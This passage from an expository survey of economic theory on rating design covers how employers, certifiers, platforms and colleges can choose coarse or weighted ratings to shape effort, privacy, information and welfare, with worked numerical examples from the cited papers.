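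Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that online platforms may already follow this pattern. The delivery services Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, which resembles lower censorship. Most Airbnb listings have very high ratings, which resembles upper censorship. These comparisons are only suggestive, because working harder may not make a grocery delivery riskier, and Airbnb's ratings might cluster at the top because guests are generous.

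## Rating several agents, or one agent over time

When one employee works once, and ability and luck are both normally distributed, publishing exact figures gives the strongest incentive. This can change if the employer has a second result to publish, such as a colleague's output or the employee's own output from last year. Like the independent test of ability in the last section, the second result can weaken the incentive, so the employer has to decide whether to show it, hide it or mix it with the employee's latest result.

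### How a colleague's result changes the incentive

When an employer chooses two colleagues in the same way, their abilities tend to be similar, so if one does well, the audience thinks better of the other's ability. But Yildirim points out that the good result also makes the other's output weaker evidence of effort, because talent now explains more of it. The colleague's result moves the wage and the evidence of effort in opposite directions, which lowers their covariance and weakens the incentive. Yildirim proves that if each employee's market sees only that employee's rating, he works harder when the rating shows only his own output than when it shows everyone's.

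Let each ability have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and let luck be independent with variance σ_ε². Effort costs e²/2. The employer gives each employee's market a single number, his own output plus k times his colleague's. The market knows k but can't separate the two parts. Extra effort raises this rating one for one, so the employee's effort equals the amount by which the wage rises with each point of the rating:

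effort = cov(ability, rating)/Var(rating) = (1 + 0.8k)/((1 + σ_ε²)(1 + k²) + 1.6k)

A small positive k adds 0.8k to the numerator, because the colleague's result is informative about the employee's ability. It also adds 1.6k to the denominator, because it makes the rating vary more. The first effect is stronger if luck varies more than ability. If ability varies more, the second effect is stronger and a negative k is better.

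| Variance of luck | Effort if the market sees both results | Effort if it sees only his own | Effort with the best mix | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.200 | 0.210 | Own result + 0.22 × colleague's |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Own result alone |
| 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.800 | 0.862 | Own result − 0.27 × colleague's |

Yildirim proves that when everything is normally distributed, no other confidential rating induces more effort than the best mix. If agents' luck is independent, the best rating rewards an agent for colleagues' good results when luck varies more than ability and penalises the agent for them when ability varies more, however many colleagues there are.

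Colleagues may also share some of their luck, as salespeople in the same region do. The employer then has more reason to subtract the colleague's result, since this removes shared luck from the rating. In the top row of the table, the employer should do so once the correlation in luck exceeds 0.3. A market that saw both results would hold a colleague's success against the employee only if luck were more correlated than ability, which here means a correlation in luck above 0.8. If employees can help one another, a colleague's success is also evidence of the employee's effort, so the rating should reward that success more.

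The choice of rating can affect whom a firm should hire. In the bottom row, effort would be 0.8 under all three rules if the two abilities were unrelated. If the abilities are similar, effort falls to 0.66 when the market sees everything and rises to 0.86 under the best mix. So a firm that discloses everything gains from hiring people with different talents, while a firm that uses the best mix gains from hiring similar people.

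### Confidential and public ratings

These gains depend on confidentiality. If the employer published both employees' mixed ratings, anyone could work out the two outputs from the two numbers. Effort in the top row would then fall from 0.210 to 0.179.

Yildirim proves that public ratings never give any agent a stronger incentive than the best confidential ones. A confidential rating has to make sense only to the market that sees it, while a public rating has to make sense to people who also see everyone else's. Making ratings public therefore rules out some wage schedules and never adds any. Agents prefer public ratings because they work less for the same average wage. In the middle row, the cost of effort is 0.125 with confidential ratings and 0.082 with public ones.

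Yildirim sees a parallel in pay secrecy. About 60 percent of private-sector workers in the United States say their employer bans or discourages discussing pay, while laws increasingly promote openness. This fits the theory, but employers may also want secrecy because it helps them in wage bargaining.

If ratings must be public and the agents find effort about equally costly, full disclosure is best, however similar their abilities are and whatever form luck takes. Hiding some information can be better if their costs differ a lot. Suppose two agents have equally variable abilities, and effort costs one of them c times as much as the other. Yildirim's condition then implies that partial disclosure is best once the correlation between their abilities reaches 2√c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.94 for c = 2 and 0.6 for c = 9.

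For example, suppose luck has a variance of 1, the agents' abilities have a correlation of 0.8, and effort costs one agent e²/2 and the other e²/18. Under full disclosure, their efforts are 0.40 and 3.64. The best public rating is a single figure, the low-cost agent's output plus about 0.05 times the other's. It changes the efforts to 0.02 and 4.49, raising the total from 4.05 to 4.51. The low-cost agent works harder because the market can no longer use his colleague's output to judge him, but the colleague has almost no reason to work. Confidential ratings avoid this problem, with efforts of 0.5 and 4.5.

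### Combining old and new results

The same approach works for several measures of one agent. Suppose a school records attendance, which depends only on effort, and a test score, which depends only on ability. If it reports both, employers judge ability from the test alone and students have no reason to attend. *Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) solves a similar example in which ability has a variance of 3 and each measure has an error variance of 1. Reporting an equally weighted average of the two measures leads to an effort of 0.6. The best report gives attendance two thirds of the weight and raises effort to 0.75.

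Measures from different dates are also hard to compare because an agent's effort can change over time. In Holmström's model, if ability stays the same, effort falls as the audience learns how able the agent is. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of a ride platform. A driver's first reviews change passengers' beliefs the most, so he works less hard as reviews accumulate.

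Hörner and Lambert ask how a rating should combine past results to get the most effort. In their simplest case, an employee works for three rounds, and luck adds a variance of 1 to each round's result. Employers pay in advance, so he makes no effort in the last round. He values next round's wage half as much as this round's. Employers in the second round see his first result, and employers in the third round see a mix of the first two.

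The best estimate of the agent's ability would weight the two results equally. But the third-round wage comes one round after his second-round effort and two rounds after his first-round effort, so weight on the second result motivates him twice as much as weight on the first.

| Variance of ability | What third-round employers see | Effort in round 1 | Effort in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
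| 1 | Both results | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 × first + 0.73 × second | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 5 | Both results | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.24 × second − 0.24 × first | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

In the last row, a good first result lowers the agent's later rating. Subtracting that result removes some of the effect of his ability on the rating, just as subtracting a colleague's result did, so the wage responds more to second-round effort. With this discounting, the first weight is negative if the variance of ability is above 3, whereas equal weights are best without discounting. Hörner and Lambert compare negative weights to the common practice of judging managers against the previous year's performance.

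Their general model has results arriving continuously and ability that drifts. They prove that, among ratings that lead to effort independent of past results, none does better than a weighted sum of past results. Coarse grades therefore can't beat the best weighted sum, and random errors only lower effort. Let r be the employee's discount rate, which is higher if he is more impatient, and let κ be the rate at which the best estimate of ability discounts old results. If the unit of time is such that ability drifts back towards its average at rate 1, the best weight on a result of age t is proportional to

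e^(−κt) + √r·(1 − √r)/(κ − √r) · e^(−rt)

The designer can keep two running scores, each of which adds new results and gradually reduces the weight on old ones. One reduces that weight at the same rate as the best estimate of ability does, and the other at the employee's discount rate. Each score is a *Markov process*, meaning that only its present value is needed to predict its future. The rating is the sum of the two scores and is not a Markov process, so two employees with the same rating today may have different prospects.

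With κ = 4 and r = 0.5, the best rating gives a result one unit old about 5 percent of the weight of a new one, compared with 2 percent in the best estimate. A patient employee cares about distant wages, so the rating should count his work for longer. With r = 3, the weight is positive for results up to about 0.58 units old and slightly negative for older ones. The best rating is the same as the best estimate only at r = 1.

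Hörner and Lambert point out that credit ratings aren't Markov processes either, and a mixture of fast and slow processes fits them better than a single process. But credit ratings could have this pattern for other reasons, and the agencies may not be trying to motivate borrowers.

These ratings also require past ratings to stay confidential. If third-round employers could see the second-round rating, they would know the first result and could work out the second. Hörner and Lambert show that if the designer has only one measure and past ratings stay public, the best public rating is the best estimate of ability. With r = 3, this rating weakens the incentive by about 7 percent but makes the market better informed.

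An agent with a lasting reputation might also be tempted to build it up and then exploit it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) studies this with a seller of used phones who has a public credibility score. If buyers correct for gaps in the feedback behind the score, the seller does best by either always being honest or always deceiving, and so gains nothing from managing the score over time.

### Telling agents how they are doing

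An employer may also choose how much to tell the employee. In Hörner and Lambert's model this makes no difference, because his wage rises linearly with his rating, so his incentive is the same however well he has done. The choice matters if he needs to reach a fixed standard. Hansen (2010), in *The Benefits of Limited Feedback in Organizations*, studies an employee who works for two periods and then keeps his job only if his employer thinks he is able enough. The employer sees both results and decides beforehand what to tell him about the first.

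An employee who learns that he is on the borderline works hardest in the second period. His effort falls as his estimated ability moves away from the standard in either direction. Two standard deviations away, it is only 14 percent of its peak. (The standard deviation here is that of the employer's final estimate, given the first result.)

Hansen calls the first effect of feedback *effort risk*. Suppose an employee is equally likely to be on the borderline or two standard deviations above it. If his employer tells him which, his effort is either 100 or 14 percent of the peak. If it tells him nothing, his effort is 57 percent of the peak. Average effort is the same in both cases, but feedback raises the average cost of effort by 58 percent because that cost grows with the square of effort.

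The second effect, the *coasting incentive*, changes effort in the first period. Suppose the employee knows that he will learn his exact result. If it puts him above the standard, the employer expects him to relax and so credits more of his second result to ability. The further above the standard he is, the less effort the employer expects, which gives him a reason to work harder in the first period. If he is below the standard, a better first result would bring him closer to the borderline, where the employer expects more effort, so he has a reason to hold back.

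The coasting incentive is zero at the standard, strongest about 0.7 standard deviations above it, and weak for the very best results. Effort risk is high for borderline results and the very best ones, where effort differs most from what the employee would do without feedback. If first-period effort would otherwise be too low, the policy with the greatest total benefit, net of effort costs, therefore reveals exact results only in a limited range above the standard. Employees with bad, borderline or brilliant results all get the same message. Hansen describes this as revealing the centre of the distribution and hiding the tails.

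The policy that gets the most effort from workers reveals every result above the standard. Workers would produce more under it than under Hansen's best policy, but the extra output would be worth less than the added burden of their more uneven effort. Both policies require commitment, because after seeing the first result the employer would like to tell every worker that they are on the borderline.

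Hansen assumes that other firms can't see the results. If they can, and staying in the industry brings a fixed benefit, the same kind of policy is best only if average ability is high enough. Otherwise it may be best to reveal nothing, or to reveal all results above some cutoff.

### When the only news is a breakthrough

In some careers the results themselves are coarse. A researcher either makes a discovery or doesn't, and a young lawyer may wait years for an important case. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) models an agent who may or may not be able, and nobody knows which. Only an able agent can succeed, and effort makes success come sooner. Until he succeeds, the market pays him what it expects him to produce.

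Suppose half of all beginners are able, and an able one would have succeeded by now with probability 80 percent, while the others never succeed. A beginner with no success yet is able with probability 1/6. If the market had expected more effort, so that an able beginner would have succeeded with probability 90 percent, that probability would fall to 1/11. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) finds a similar effect for experts who advise on projects. More effort on a project makes its failure a worse sign of the expert's ability, so making effort easier can lead experts to stop giving advice.

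The agent's incentive in Bonatti and Hörner's model depends on how much more he will earn after a success than without one. If the market expects him to work hard next year, it will pay him more next year even if he hasn't succeeded, so he works less hard this year. In Holmström's model, the level of pay doesn't affect the incentive, and efforts at different dates are independent.

As a result, effort may rise at first, but once it starts to fall it keeps falling. Under a mild condition on costs, wages follow the same pattern for agents who haven't succeeded. Bonatti and Hörner cite personnel records from an American service firm, where the real wages of employees who went eight years without promotion first rose and then fell. They acknowledge that the same pattern could arise if employees gain skills while the firm learns about their ability.

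The agent also works "too little, too late", as they put it. He works too little because his employer pays him in advance and he ignores what a success is worth to others, so by the end of the contract he makes no effort. He works too late because the prospect of wages without success lets him put effort off. In an earlier version, *Career Concerns with Coarse Information* (2011), Bonatti and Hörner found that both problems get worse if the market can see how hard he works. Employers can reduce both problems by committing to a wage schedule that delays pay, which leads the agent to work earlier.

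## Deciding what the rule is for: effort, information, privacy or welfare

Most of the rules so far aim to maximize effort. A designer may also care how much the audience learns, how much privacy agents keep, or how much of a burden the effort is for them. The power company's options rank differently on each of these goals. The table uses the earlier example, with w spread evenly between 0 and 1, α = 1 and β = 0.1.

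| What the company publishes | Average saving | Neighbours' average squared error about w | Average cost to a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0 |
| One mark at 0.32 | 0.550 | 0.083 | 0.0053 |
| One mark at 0.82 | 0.550 | 0.021 | 0.0053 |
| Marks at 0.26 and 1 | 0.584 | 0.029 | 0.0082 |
| Exact figures | 0.595 | 0 | 0.0046 |

The last column is the payoff an average household loses by saving more than it would in private. Average reputation is 0.5 under every rule, so gains in reputation don't offset this loss.

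Exact figures produce the most saving and give neighbours the most information, but leave households no privacy. A single mark produces only about half as much extra saving, yet burdens households slightly more overall, because the burden grows with the square of the extra amount each household saves. Under exact figures, nearly every household saves about 0.1 extra. With a mark, just under a third of households do all the extra saving, up to 0.32 each.

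### Privacy

Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan measure privacy by how badly the audience misjudges people. For each agent, they take the difference between his true w and his reputation, square it, and average the result over the population:

V = E[(w − E[w | feedback])²]

If V is 0, the neighbours know every household's w. If the company publishes nothing, V is the variance of w, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for an even spread.

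A single mark divides households into those with w below u and those above it, so

V = (u³ + (1 − u)³)/12

With the mark at 0.32, u is 0 and every household earns the flag, so the neighbours learn nothing and V is 0.083. With the mark at 0.82, u is 0.5 and V is 0.021. Average saving is 0.55 either way, but the lower mark gives households four times as much privacy. Compared with publishing nothing, it gives them the same privacy and 10 percent more saving.

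This works only if the neighbours would think the worst of a house without a flag. A mark of 0.25 is safer, because every household will reach it as long as neighbours would assume that a house without a flag has a w below about 0.19. Average saving is then 0.531.

Since V is an average, it can hide what happens to a few people. With the mark at 0.4, V is 0.064, which looks fairly private. But about 8 percent of households go without a flag, and the neighbours know that each has a w below 0.084. These households have the most to lose from exposure. A designer who cares about privacy should therefore check V within each category as well as overall. V also leaves out what the company knows, and the company still reads every meter.

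Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan point out that earlier work protected privacy by limiting how many people see an action rather than how much of it they see. If a household's concern for reputation is proportional to the number of neighbours who see its figure, showing exact figures to 51 percent of them also gives an average saving of 0.55. The average V over all the neighbours is then 0.041, about half of what the mark at 0.32 achieves.

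They suggest that a designer could set a minimum for V and look for the rule that meets it with the highest average action, but they leave this problem unsolved. Judging by the table, the number of marks isn't a good guide to privacy. The pair at 0.26 and 1 beats the single mark at 0.82 on both saving and privacy, because everybody reaches its lower mark, so that mark reveals nothing.

When results are noisy, privacy always has a price. If ability is normally distributed and effort simply adds to output, the incentive to work equals the variance of reputations divided by the variance of ability. V is the part of the variance in ability that the audience can't see, so

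c′(e*) = 1 − V/σ_η²

In the earlier example, where ability and luck both have a variance of 1, exact output gives a V and an effort of 0.5 each. A pass mark in the middle raises V to 0.68 and lowers effort to 0.32. Any rule that hides more about ability reduces effort in proportion.

### Information, when people can stay away

A designer who wants to inform the audience wants V as small as possible. The power company can achieve this by publishing exact figures, because it has a meter in every house. Many certifiers can only measure firms that volunteer. A firm that wants an environmental label has to apply, pay for tests and wait, and may decide not to bother.

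In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) studied a certifier, such as a non-profit organisation, whose only aim is to inform consumers. Each firm's quality, q, is fixed, and only the firm knows it. Applying costs c, and the certifier then measures q perfectly and reports it under a scheme it announced beforehand. The firm's payoff is the quality that consumers expect, minus c if it applied.

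Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.4. If the certifier reports exact scores, only firms with quality above 0.8 apply. A firm at 0.8 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 by applying and also gets 0.4 by staying away, because that is the average quality of uncertified firms. A firm at 0.6 would get only 0.2 by applying, so it stays away, and consumers can't tell it from the worst firm.

Now suppose the certifier reports only "pass" for firms between 0.4 and 0.8, and still gives exact scores above 0.8. Firms that pass have an average quality of 0.6 and uncertified firms 0.2, so passing is worth 0.4. That is just enough to cover the cost, and the firms in the middle apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honours scheme.

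| Scheme | Firms that apply | Consumers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Quality above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass–fail, with the mark at 0.5 | Quality above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Honours: pass from 0.4, exact scores from 0.8 | Quality above 0.4 | 0.011 |

Under the honours scheme in this example, consumers still know the exact quality of the top fifth, and they can now tell the middle firms from the bad ones. With other distributions, the certifier may have to put some firms that previously had exact scores into the pass group to make passing attractive enough. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarse scheme still beats exact scores whenever applying is costly. If the certifier moves only a narrow band of firms into the pass group, consumers misjudge each of them only slightly, and the squared errors are tiny compared with the gain from shrinking the large uncertified group.

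They also prove that the best scheme is either honours or pass–fail, with no need for several middle grades, unless the certifier has to use one scheme for firms with different reputations. Several grades can then be best, because a silver award may be worth the effort for a firm that consumers distrust but not for one they already admire.

Pass–fail is the most informative when applying is expensive and low quality is common. Suppose the density of quality falls linearly to zero at q = 1. Pass–fail is then best once the application cost c exceeds about 0.41. At c = 0.5, the lowest pass mark that makes applying worthwhile is 2/3, and 11 percent of firms apply, compared with about 3 percent under exact scores. Consumers' average squared error is 0.031 with pass–fail and 0.045 with exact scores. Giving the best firms exact scores would lower the average quality in the pass group, so the certifier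 would have to raise the pass mark and lose applicants.

If the density instead rises from zero at q = 0, exact scores may attract no applicants. Even the best firm gains at most 1/3 from an exact score, because the average uncertified firm is fairly good, so nobody would apply when c = 0.5. A pass group that includes nearly every firm would still attract applicants at that cost.

The argument predicts coarse grades for voluntary labels and fine ones for compulsory labels. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading information for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries. Only five of these used exact scores or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Five compulsory labels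 is a very small sample, and governments may be more likely to require a label when quality is easy to measure.

Another explanation for coarse labels is that consumers find exact figures confusing. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's draft *Coarse Grades* (2014) describes a test of this idea. In 2005, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the EnergyGuide figures with stars. The Commission ran tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact energy costs. So coarse grades inform the public better only when more firms choose to be graded as a result.

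A certifier with other motives may choose a coarse scheme that gives consumers almost no information. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite Alessandro Lizzeri's result that a certifier that wants to maximise its fees should pass all but the very worst firms. Every firm then pays to avoid being mistaken for the worst, just as every household reaches a mark of 0.32.

### Welfare, when effort is a costly race

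Saving electricity helps people other than the saver. In the table at the start of this section, exact figures leave each household 0.0046 worse off but save an extra 0.095 units of power. They are worthwhile overall if a unit saved is worth more than about 0.05 to everyone else. A single mark is worthwhile only if a unit is worth more than about 0.11.

Cramming for an entrance exam may do very little for anyone but the student. In many countries a single test decides who goes to which college, and students spend years on practice problems and test technique. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reporting results more coarsely could leave every student better off. Under the proposed rule, students ranked within a certain band get the same score, and a lottery distributes that band's college places among them.

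Suppose a student of ability x values a place at x times its quality, y, minus the cost of preparing. With exact ranks, the ablest student gets the best place, the next ablest gets the next best, and so on. Competition then leaves a student of ability x with the payoff

U(x) = ∫₀ˣ y(s) ds

where y(s) is the quality of the place that a student of ability s gets. If the colleges pool everybody, nobody prepares, and the student gets x times the average quality. Suppose the quality of places is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result depends on how ability varies:

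| Density of ability | Payoff of the ablest student with exact ranks | Payoff of the ablest student with one lottery | Who gains from the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 0.33 | 0.50 | Everyone |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.50 | Everyone except the ablest, who breaks even |
| Falls in a straight line to zero | 0.67 | 0.50 | The least able 87 percent |

When able students are common, the ablest one gets a place worth 1 but spends effort worth 0.67 to stay ahead of rivals who are nearly as good. He prefers the lottery, which gives him an average place for no effort. When able students are rare, he has less competition and keeps more of the value of his place, so the lottery makes him worse off.

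Within a pooled band, the gain from pooling starts at zero for the least able student, rises with ability and then falls, so if the ablest student in the band doesn't lose, nobody does. Krishna and colleagues prove that nobody loses, whatever the places are worth, when students in the band are concentrated towards its upper end. One way to find such bands is to plot the share of students below each ability level and imagine a string stretched tightly over the curve. Wherever the string runs straight above the curve, pooling the students beneath it leaves none of them worse off.

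The conditions under which pooling benefits everyone are almost the opposite of those under which it raises effort. Krishna and colleagues point out that pooling can't benefit everyone in the cases where Moldovanu and colleagues found that it raises effort.

A designer may accept that some students lose if the average payoff rises. In the last row of the table, it rises from 0.133 to 0.167, although the top 13 percent lose. Xiao proves that if nobody has to stay out and the designer can't pay subsidies, pooling everyone maximises average welfare when the failure rate rises with ability. If the failure rate falls with ability, full separation is best, because the few people far ahead of the rest gain more from keeping their places than everyone else gains from working less. Averages depend on how the designer compares one student's effort with another's, a comparison that isn't needed to judge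 whether a rule leaves nobody worse off.

### The Turkish estimates

Krishna and colleagues applied their method to data on Turkish college applicants. Nobody records how burdensome exam preparation is for a student, so they inferred it from behaviour. Students can retake the Turkish exam each year, and those who could gain most from a slightly better rank are the most likely to do so. Krishna and colleagues therefore used retaking rates to estimate the value of a better rank. They then used choices about private tutoring and selective schools to estimate how much money and effort students will spend for a better score. From these estimates, they inferred how ability varies and simulated different rules.

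Pooling the lowest-scoring 52 percent of students leaves nobody worse off, whatever the college places are worth. Under the estimated values of those places, the pool can include up to 63 percent of students without making anyone worse off. With a pool of that size, average welfare rises by 32 percent across all students and by 83 percent among those in the pool.

The pooled students gain in different ways. The weakest get a better place on average than they would have earned. The strongest get a worse one, but what they save on tutors and cram schools outweighs the loss. Students above the pool keep their places and are as well off as before. With the smaller pool they are slightly better off, because the students below them have less reason to try to overtake them.

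These gains apply to students who know they are in the pool but haven't yet learned the lottery result. Afterwards, some will have a worse place than they would have earned and may well feel cheated.

The theory also assumes that students agree on which colleges are best, that they can choose their score exactly, and that preparation has no value in itself. Krishna and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by simulating the larger pool with random scores and retakes, and students of every initial standing still gained. The third assumption matters more, because if cramming also teaches students something useful, the estimated gains are too high.

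They also ran an experiment in which 602 people bought "virtual study materials" to reach the entry thresholds of imaginary colleges. Pooling raised total welfare by 18.9 percent, compared with a predicted 20 percent. Low-ability participants gained more than 70 percent. High-ability participants, who should have been unaffected, lost 1.7 percent because some just above the pool gave up a guaranteed place to join the lottery. They could have kept their original choice, so they may have liked the lottery. Each participant faced fixed thresholds and had no rivals, so the experiment tested whether people respond to the rule as predicted, but not whether the thresholds would settle where the theory predicts.

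### The objection that someone needs the information

Unlike neighbours who see a green flag, an employer or a college has to act on the feedback it sees, and coarse feedback may lead it to choose badly. The Turkish estimates include only the students' welfare, so they leave out any benefit to colleges or future employers from matching able students with good colleges.

Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, tested the objection with 926 people acting as hiring managers. The managers saw candidates' grades on a maths test and earned more if the wages they offered matched the candidates' maths ability, as measured by the SAT, an American college entrance test. Some saw grades on a nine-step scale, from C− to A+, and others on a three-step scale. With three steps, wages matched ability less well, and managers relied more on what they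 already believed about the candidates.

How this reliance affected women and men depended on the manager. Coarse grades didn't significantly widen the average gender gap in wages. But among the quarter of managers who most strongly believed men were better at maths, the gap was small with nine grades and reached about 45 SAT points when the three grades were A−, A and A+. Managers who believed women were better showed the reverse pattern. Hiding detail from an audience with strong prejudices therefore gives those prejudices more influence.

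The names of the categories also mattered. Managers understood that B−, B and B+ carried the same information as A−, A and A+, but they still gave higher wages to the candidates with A grades. In the models, by assumption, the audience corrects for such differences in names.

The objection applies to some coarse rules more than others. If agents can opt out, the realistic alternative to a coarse grade may be no grade, as it was for Harbaugh and Rasmusen's middling firms. A rule can also be coarse only where competition is wasteful. With the larger Turkish pool, the top 37 percent of students are still ranked exactly, and selective colleges choose from that group.

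*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) gives a reason why a college might prefer not to see test scores. In its model, the college is worse off when society dislikes its admission decisions, and not requiring scores reduces that harm. This doesn't show that students or the public are better off when the college has less information.

| Objective | Best kind of rule | Reason |
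|---|---|---|
| Effort, when agents know their type | Exact figures if types are evenly spread, or a low mark if most types are low and a few are very high | A low mark moves many agents at once, and the few very high types make passing more attractive |
| Effort, when ability and luck are normally distributed | Exact results | Hiding results weakens the link between effort and reputation |
| Privacy with some effort | A mark that almost everyone reaches | The audience learns little, but agents still work to avoid missing the mark |
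| Information, when the designer can measure everyone | Exact figures | Nobody can stay away |
| Information, when applying is costly | A pass grade, usually with exact scores at the top | Middling agents apply because they share a grade with better ones |
| Agents' welfare in a costly race | Pooling bands in which agents are concentrated near the top | The effort saved is worth more than the better prizes lost |

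## Guarding against manipulation and broken promises

Every rule so far has relied on an accurate measure and a designer who keeps its word, but either can fail. A household might earn its green flag by running an extension lead from next door, which lowers its meter reading without saving any power. A company that has read the meters might give flags to a few houses that just missed the cutoff.

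### Effort that only improves the measure

Economists call effort that improves a measure and nothing else *window dressing*. Saeedi and Shourideh add it to the career-concerns model, in which the agent doesn't know his own ability. He can put effort into window dressing or into real work, which raises both his measured result and the value of what he does. As with ordinary effort in that model, the audience discounts his result for the window dressing it expects, so he does it to avoid looking worse than he is.

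Suppose a student's exam score is the sum of his ability, what he learns, what he gains from practising test tricks, and luck. Ability has a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 1, so each extra point raises his expected wage by 0.8. If learning and tricks each cost him half the square of the effort, he puts 0.8 into both. Employers gain 0.8 from his learning, and the two efforts together cost him 0.64, so the net benefit is 0.16.

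A pass mark in the middle keeps 64 percent of the incentive, so learning and tricks both fall to about 0.51. The net benefit rises to 0.25, almost exactly the most any rule can achieve here. But the school gives up some learning to reduce tricks. The score depends only on the sum of the two, so no rule based on it can encourage one and discourage the other.

Saeedi and Shourideh call a measure like this *reducible*, meaning that the distribution of results depends only on a single index of the two efforts. The designer can choose how strong the incentive is, and the agent then raises the index in whatever way is easiest for him. If tricks are much easier than learning, he will mostly practise tricks under any rule. To do better, the designer needs a measure on which the two efforts have distinguishable effects.

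### When pooling one tail helps

Saeedi and Shourideh give an example of such a measure. Suppose a seller can improve a product or pay for good reviews. Improving the product is risky, since an effort of a₁ adds a₁ to its value on average, with a standard deviation of a₁. Paid reviews reliably add a₂ to the seller's score and nothing to the product's value. The score is the product's value plus a₂, plus luck with a variance of 1, and buyers pay the value they expect given what the platform shows them.

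The table gives results for improvement costs of 0.2a₁² and review costs of 0.5a₂². When a rule has several equilibria, the table shows the one with the most real work.

| What buyers see | Real work (a₁) | Paid reviews (a₂) | Value minus effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| The worst half pooled, the rest exact | 2.59 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| The best half pooled, the rest exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

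Very low scores usually come from risky improvements that failed, so pooling them makes improvements more attractive. It also makes paid reviews less useful to sellers, because a few extra points don't help if the score stays in the pool. Pooling the best half of scores removes the reward for a successful improvement, so real work falls sharply.

The general condition concerns the ratio of how strongly an extra point indicates real work to how strongly it indicates paid reviews. In this example with exact scores, an extra point at the average score is equally strong evidence of both. Two points above the average, it is 2.6 times as strong for real work as for paid reviews. More than 1.25 points below the average, a higher score is evidence against real work. Saeedi and Shourideh prove that if this ratio always rises or always falls with the score, the rule with the greatest total benefit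 pools the scores in one tail and publishes the rest.

Which tail of the results to pool depends on whether window dressing or real work spreads results out more, relative to how much it raises the average. If window dressing is the easier way to raise the average, the designer should pool the top when window dressing adds more relative spread and the bottom when real work does. If real work is easier, the advice reverses.

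Saeedi and Shourideh say that pooling can help even when higher results are always stronger evidence of both efforts, a case where full disclosure would be best with a single task. The example they give for this doesn't show it, because real work makes scores more variable in the example, so pooling the worst half would raise real work just as much if paid reviews didn't exist. With paid reviews as a second task, pooling also reduces them.

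### Faked tests and weaker responses

Unlike the agents in those examples, agents often know their own ability and manipulate the measure to hide it. In *Test Design under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta study an inspector who wants to approve only products that meet a standard, when applicants can secretly fake the test's inputs.

Suppose the standard is 50, approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and each faked point costs 0.1, so nobody will fake more than ten points. With the pass mark at 50, every product with a true score of 40 or more passes. If the inspector raises the mark to 60, only products with a true score of 50 or more pass, and those between 50 and 60 pass by faking. A test that works can therefore include some faking by good applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta's best tests have a tougher mark like this one, and they also give some products below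 the standard a chance of approval, so their makers gain less from faking.

In Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), the decision-maker instead commits to responding less to the data. Suppose a lender wants to estimate a figure that varies across borrowers with a variance of 1. Each borrower inflates it by the weight the lender puts on the figure times his own skill at gaming, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the true figure. If the lender always uses the best weight for the data it receives, the weight settles at 0.68 and the average squared error is 0.318. If it commits to a weight of 0.59, borrowers inflate less and the error falls to 0.289.

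The lender will be tempted to break this commitment. Once borrowers have reported figures in the expectation of a weight of 0.59, the lender's best weight is 0.74, which would cut the error to 0.258. Borrowers who expect this change will inflate their figures more.

Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025) proposes a solution in which an intermediary combines several measures into one score. The intermediary gives some measures too little weight in order to discourage distortion, and others too much so that the score is right on average. Because the audience sees only the score, it can't restore the weights it would prefer afterwards, so it doesn't need to promise not to.

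A designer can look for manipulation by comparing the published measure with one that agents have no reason to distort. If exam scores rise after a school starts publishing them but scores on an unannounced test don't, students are probably preparing for the exam without learning more of the subject. A cluster of scores just above a pass mark is weaker evidence, because honest agents' scores also bunch there.

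### The temptation to relabel

Suppose a college has 100 classes of 30 students, and half the students in each class are able. The rule is to give able students an A and everyone else a B, so employers are certain that a student with an A is able and one with a B isn't. If each student's reputation is the probability that he is able, the reputations in each class add up to 15.

Suppose one instructor gives all 30 of his students an A. The college has awarded 1,515 A's, of which 1,500 went to able students, so an A is worth 0.99. Reputations in his class add up to 29.7. The other 99 classes lose 14.7 between them, or about 0.15 each, too little for anyone to notice. The instructor has little reason not to do this, because his students have already done their work by the time he grades them.

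If every instructor does the same, an A is worth 0.5 and the reputations in each class again add up to 15, so no class gains. Employers learn nothing, and next year's students have no reason to earn an A.

The damage is greater if employers need a certain level of confidence, say if they hire only students who are at least 75 percent likely to be able. The college would then like each class to give exactly 20 A's, to the 15 able students and five others, so that two thirds of all students get jobs. If the classes averaged even slightly more A's, employers would hire nobody. A college that can't control its instructors may therefore end up with no students hired.

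One remedy is to print the share of A's next to each grade. Employers who saw that all 30 students in a class had an A would value each student at 0.5, and the instructor's students would be no better off on average than under the honest rule. This works only if employers take the share into account. The other remedy is to limit what instructors can do.

### Persuasion without a binding promise

Some recent theory suggests that designers need less commitment than Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split commitment into three parts: the audience knows which tests the designer ran, the designer discloses every result, and the designer can't invent results. They assume only the third.

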